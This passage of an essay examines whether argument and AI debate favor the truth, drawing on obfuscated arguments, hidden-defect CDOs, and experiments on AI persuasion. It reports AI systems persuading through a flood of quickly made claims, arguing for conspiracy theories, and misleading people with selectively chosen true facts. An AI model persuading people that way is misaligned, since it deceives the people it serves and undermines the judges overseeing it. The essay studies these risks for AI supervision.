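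Instant confirmation saves the judge six minutes but does nothing about Bob's 50 hours.

A tool that speeds up both debaters helps Bob if Alice's report stays the same length, because he can then find the flaw in a working day. But Alice can use the same tool to write a report ten times as long in her original two hours, and Bob needs 50 hours again. Speed helps even less when the search grows exponentially. If Bob has to try possible factors one at a time, a computer a thousand times as fast lets him handle numbers only six digits longer.

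Being able to confirm correct steps quickly is still useful, because it protects honest arguers from false objections. If Alice's report is correct and Bob falsely claims that 100 of its steps are wrong, the judge needs ten hours to check them all. If the judge could confirm each step instantly, Bob's objections would cause no delay.

### Financial products with hidden defects

A financial product can have a defect that is easy to create and confirm but may be impossible to locate. A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, pools many assets, such as mortgages, and divides the payments among investors. *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (Zuckerman, 2010) gives an example with 100 mortgages that should each pay $1,000. Investors in the safest part, the senior tranche, receive the first $85,000, so they lose money only if more than $15,000 goes unpaid.

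Sellers may know that some of the assets are bad. Economists call these "lemons", after the slang for bad used cars. If a good car is worth $1,000 and 20% of cars are worthless, a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $800. Owners of good cars may then refuse to sell. Pooling should reduce this problem, because a few lemons hardly affect the senior tranche.

In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (2012), Arora, Barak and colleagues showed how a seller can remove this protection. Suppose a seller has 1,000 classes of assets, such as mortgages from one region. Twenty classes are lemons, whose assets never pay, and assets in the other classes pay half the time. Each product contains one asset from each of 100 classes and fails if more than 65 of those assets don't pay.

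If the seller picks the classes at random, a product contains two lemons on average and fails about 0.2% of the time. The seller can instead put all 20 lemon classes into one product out of every ten and keep them out of the other nine. The average number of lemons is still two, but the products with lemons fail about 11% of the time. Across all products, the failure rate is about 1.2%, six times as high as with random selection.

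Buyers can see which classes each product draws on, but not which classes are lemons. They could look for a group of products that share too many of the same classes, and with numbers this small, comparing the products two at a time would reveal it. When a seller offers thousands of products and hides the lemons carefully, buyers must solve a version of the densest subgraph problem, which computer scientists believe is infeasible to solve. A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possible group and would not be fooled.

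If someone identified the suspicious group, buyers could confirm it by counting the shared classes. Losing money doesn't necessarily help buyers find the group. In some versions of the model, they can't prove that the seller tampered with the products even after the products fail.

Unlike a debater who makes an obfuscated argument, the seller knows where the defect is, so someone with the same private information could expose it. The financial result also depends on a simple model of how assets behave. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to test against historical data.

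### What buyers' distrust costs sellers

Buyers who understand the danger can protect themselves by assuming that every seller has hidden lemons and paying less. Arora and colleagues calculated what this does to a seller who needs cash and values a dollar's worth of assets at only 90 cents. In their example, 10% of the asset classes are lemons. The table shows how much worse off the seller is than if buyers knew exactly what the assets were worth, as a percentage of what the assets would be worth without any lemons:

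| What the seller does | Loss |
|---|---|
| Sells the assets directly | 6.23% |
| Sells one well-designed CDO | About 1% |
| Sells many CDOs to buyers who can rule out tampering | 2.34% |
| Sells many CDOs to buyers who can't | 8.54% |
| Sells nothing | 9% |

When buyers can't rule out tampering, the seller is almost as badly off as if the sale hadn't happened. A seller who mixed the assets honestly would have no simple way to prove it.

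Zuckerman proposed restricting sellers instead of requiring buyers to search harder. The seller must follow a published plan that assigns positions in the pool to products. The plan comes from an expander graph, a network in which any small group of assets connects to many products. The seller can still choose where to put the lemons, but can't concentrate them enough to do much damage. Buyers only have to check that the seller followed the plan.

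With a suitable expander, a mathematical proof limits the damage from every possible placement. Mixing the assets with a random-looking code wouldn't give this guarantee, because the seller could try many codes and keep the most profitable one. The limit on ρ in FBS debate restricts the form of Alice's argument, much as requiring an expander restricts how the seller can mix the assets.

### Refusing to be convinced

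Many people respond to clever arguments as these buyers respond to CDOs. Alexander defended the habit in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), after a friend complained that job applicants lacked the basic skill of accepting a conclusion once they have a valid argument for it. Alexander replied that most people are better off without it. He had found fringe books about ancient history convincing, and then found the rebuttals just as convincing.

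Suppose a reader gives a fringe theory a 5% chance of being true. The reader is convinced by 90% of the arguments for true theories, but by 80% of the arguments for false ones. After reading a convincing book in favor of the theory, the reader should raise the 5% only to 5.6%. A better judge of arguments, who is convinced by just 10% of those for false theories, should raise it to 32%.

This habit is itself symmetric, because it protects false beliefs as well as true ones. A reader who ignores all surprising arguments about history will also ignore the correct ones. The habit leads to more accurate beliefs only when people's existing beliefs are more reliable than the ones they would otherwise be persuaded to adopt.

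People who can't check arguments might still learn which sources to trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using questions about physics, logic and probability. An AI discussed four questions with each participant and then tried to persuade them on a fifth. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted a consistently helpful AI 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the helpful AI persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%.

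The conversations alone gave people little idea of whether the AI was reliable. This matters for supervising AI on questions that nobody can answer independently, because the judge will get no feedback on those questions.

### Persuasion by volume

AI systems are already better than skilled people at persuading someone in a text conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 19,000 conversations, most of them about British policy issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had paid time to prepare.

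The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them about 13 points more. The debaters were still less persuasive than the AI after practicing against it and seeing what it would have said. In a separate experiment, an AI raised about three times as much for charity as professional canvassers.

The AI lost its lead when the researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed. Normally it wrote about 294 words in under a second, while a human debater took 95 seconds to write 54. The limits also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

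Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also barely more likely to feel that a persuader had lied when a larger share of the persuader's claims were wrong (a correlation of 0.05).

These results are strong evidence that AI can persuade by supplying a lot of information quickly. They don't show whether it persuades people of the truth, since the policy questions had no answer key. AI makes claims with very little effort and leaves the listener to check them. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, so 37 claims would leave about 23 seconds for each, including the time to read and reply.

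The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect.

### When AI argues for false beliefs

Other experiments compare AI arguments for true and false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 4,000 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it. A fact-checking system rated 91% of the theories false.

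The table shows the average change in belief on a 100-point scale:

| AI | When it argued for the theory | When it argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the AI systems weren't told to be accurate, they promoted the theories about as well as they refuted them. Telling them to be accurate gave the truth a clear advantage, partly because GPT-4o then often declined to defend the theory. GPT-5.2 mostly behaved this way without the instruction, and belief in a theory fell by 14 points when the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote it.

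Accurate statements could still mislead people. When standard GPT-4o promoted a theory, even the most accurate quarter of conversations raised belief in it by 11.5 points. An AI can mislead this way by using evidence selectively, or by putting true facts side by side to suggest a false connection.

After people talked to an AI promoting a theory, a second conversation in which an AI rebutted the false claims left them believing the theory less than they had at the start. When the first AI had argued against a theory, corrections didn't undo its effect, so people were not simply agreeing with whoever spoke last. But the correcting AI could easily identify the false claims, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen if it knew only that the conclusion was false.

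True answers do better in some other tests. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz while a persuader argued for an answer. Both the quiz takers and the human persuaders could earn bonuses.

| Persuader | Success when arguing for the right answer | Success when arguing for the wrong answer | Difference |
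|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85.1% | 35.4% | 49.8 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 42.9 points |

Part of the difference comes from quiz takers who would have picked the right answer anyway. The AI made arguments for both right and wrong answers succeed more often, but it helped wrong answers more, which narrowed the lead of right answers by about seven points. It had less room to help right answers because people already accepted most of them.

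Jones and colleagues found that the truth had a smaller advantage on harder questions. When they combined their experiments, AI persuaders changed people's minds 81% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 71% when arguing for the wrong one. The advantage appeared mainly when people were already confident in their own answer.

A puzzle about sourdough shows how a falsehood can be hard to defend. The dough doubles in size every day for ten days, and the question is when it was half its final size. The answer is day nine, but the researchers told some AI persuaders to argue for day five. Anyone can refute that answer in one step, because dough that was half its final size on day five would reach full size on day six. The persuaders gave up the false position 54% of the time. On many other questions, they never did.

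None of these experiments had an opponent in the conversation, so they are closer to consultancy than to debate. They show that people are poor at spotting falsehoods on their own.

### Truth, computing power or the form of the argument?

One view is that tools for arguing favor the truth on the whole. The quiz results and the earlier debates about short stories support this view. Alexander also thinks a small advantage can add up over time. If the true side has a 52% chance of winning each debate, it has about a 90% chance of winning most of 1,000 independent debates.

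If it wins only 48% of the time, though, repetition makes things worse by the same amount. In a later post, *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*, Alexander asked whether reasoned debate might favor the wrong side on some issues. For example, a custom might have evolved without anyone knowing why it works. People who wanted to abolish it would then have better arguments than those who wanted to keep it.

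A second view is that these tools favor whoever has more skill or computing power. This describes one-sided persuasion well. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that groups that can afford the best AI could gain power, as could the companies that decide which positions their AI will defend. *The computational hardness of pricing compound options* (Braverman and Pasricha, 2014) studies options to buy or sell other options. It estimates that pricing even some small cases could take on the order of $10^{18}$ or $10^{24}$ queries, which might give an advantage to the firm with more computers.

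Equal resources would remove that advantage but wouldn't guarantee that the debater defending the truth would win. In the table of work hours, speeding up both debaters still left Bob with 25 hours of work for each hour of Alice's.

A third view is that arguing reliably favors the truth only for robust claims and claims that a machine can check. The changes in the last two rows of that table support this view because both make finding a flaw less work than making the argument. The theorems about debate also support it, including the lower bound on how much work it takes to check a fragile argument.

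This view fits the evidence best, but it is too narrow. An opponent can check every step of a short argument, even a fragile one. Some long arguments also have flaws that are easy to find by another route, as with the sourdough. The truth has a dependable advantage when an honest opponent has the resources to find the flaw and the judge has the resources to confirm it. Robustness and machine checking each guarantee that the opponent can find the flaw, but sometimes the opponent can find it without either.

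### Who pays when judges distrust fragile arguments

When a judge rejects fragile arguments, much of the harm falls on people who are right but have no better argument. Suppose a nurse suspects that an infusion pump sometimes gives too much of a drug. The nurse's argument depends on a patient's chart, the pump's clock, a software update and a lab result, and it fails if any of these is wrong. If the nurse is right but the hospital dismisses the argument and keeps using the pump, patients remain at risk of an overdose.

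The rule also favors people who can pay for more evidence. A drug company can run several more trials so that its case no longer depends on any one of them. A patient who suspects a rare side effect can't do that, even if the suspicion is correct.

Some honest people can avoid this burden by changing how they work. Zuckerman notes that sellers might voluntarily adopt a tamper-resistant design because it would attract buyers. A software company can build a program from small parts that others can test separately. The nurse can't redesign the evidence after the fact, but the hospital could take the pump out of use while someone tests it. If the nurse is right, that would do far less harm than waiting for a robust argument.
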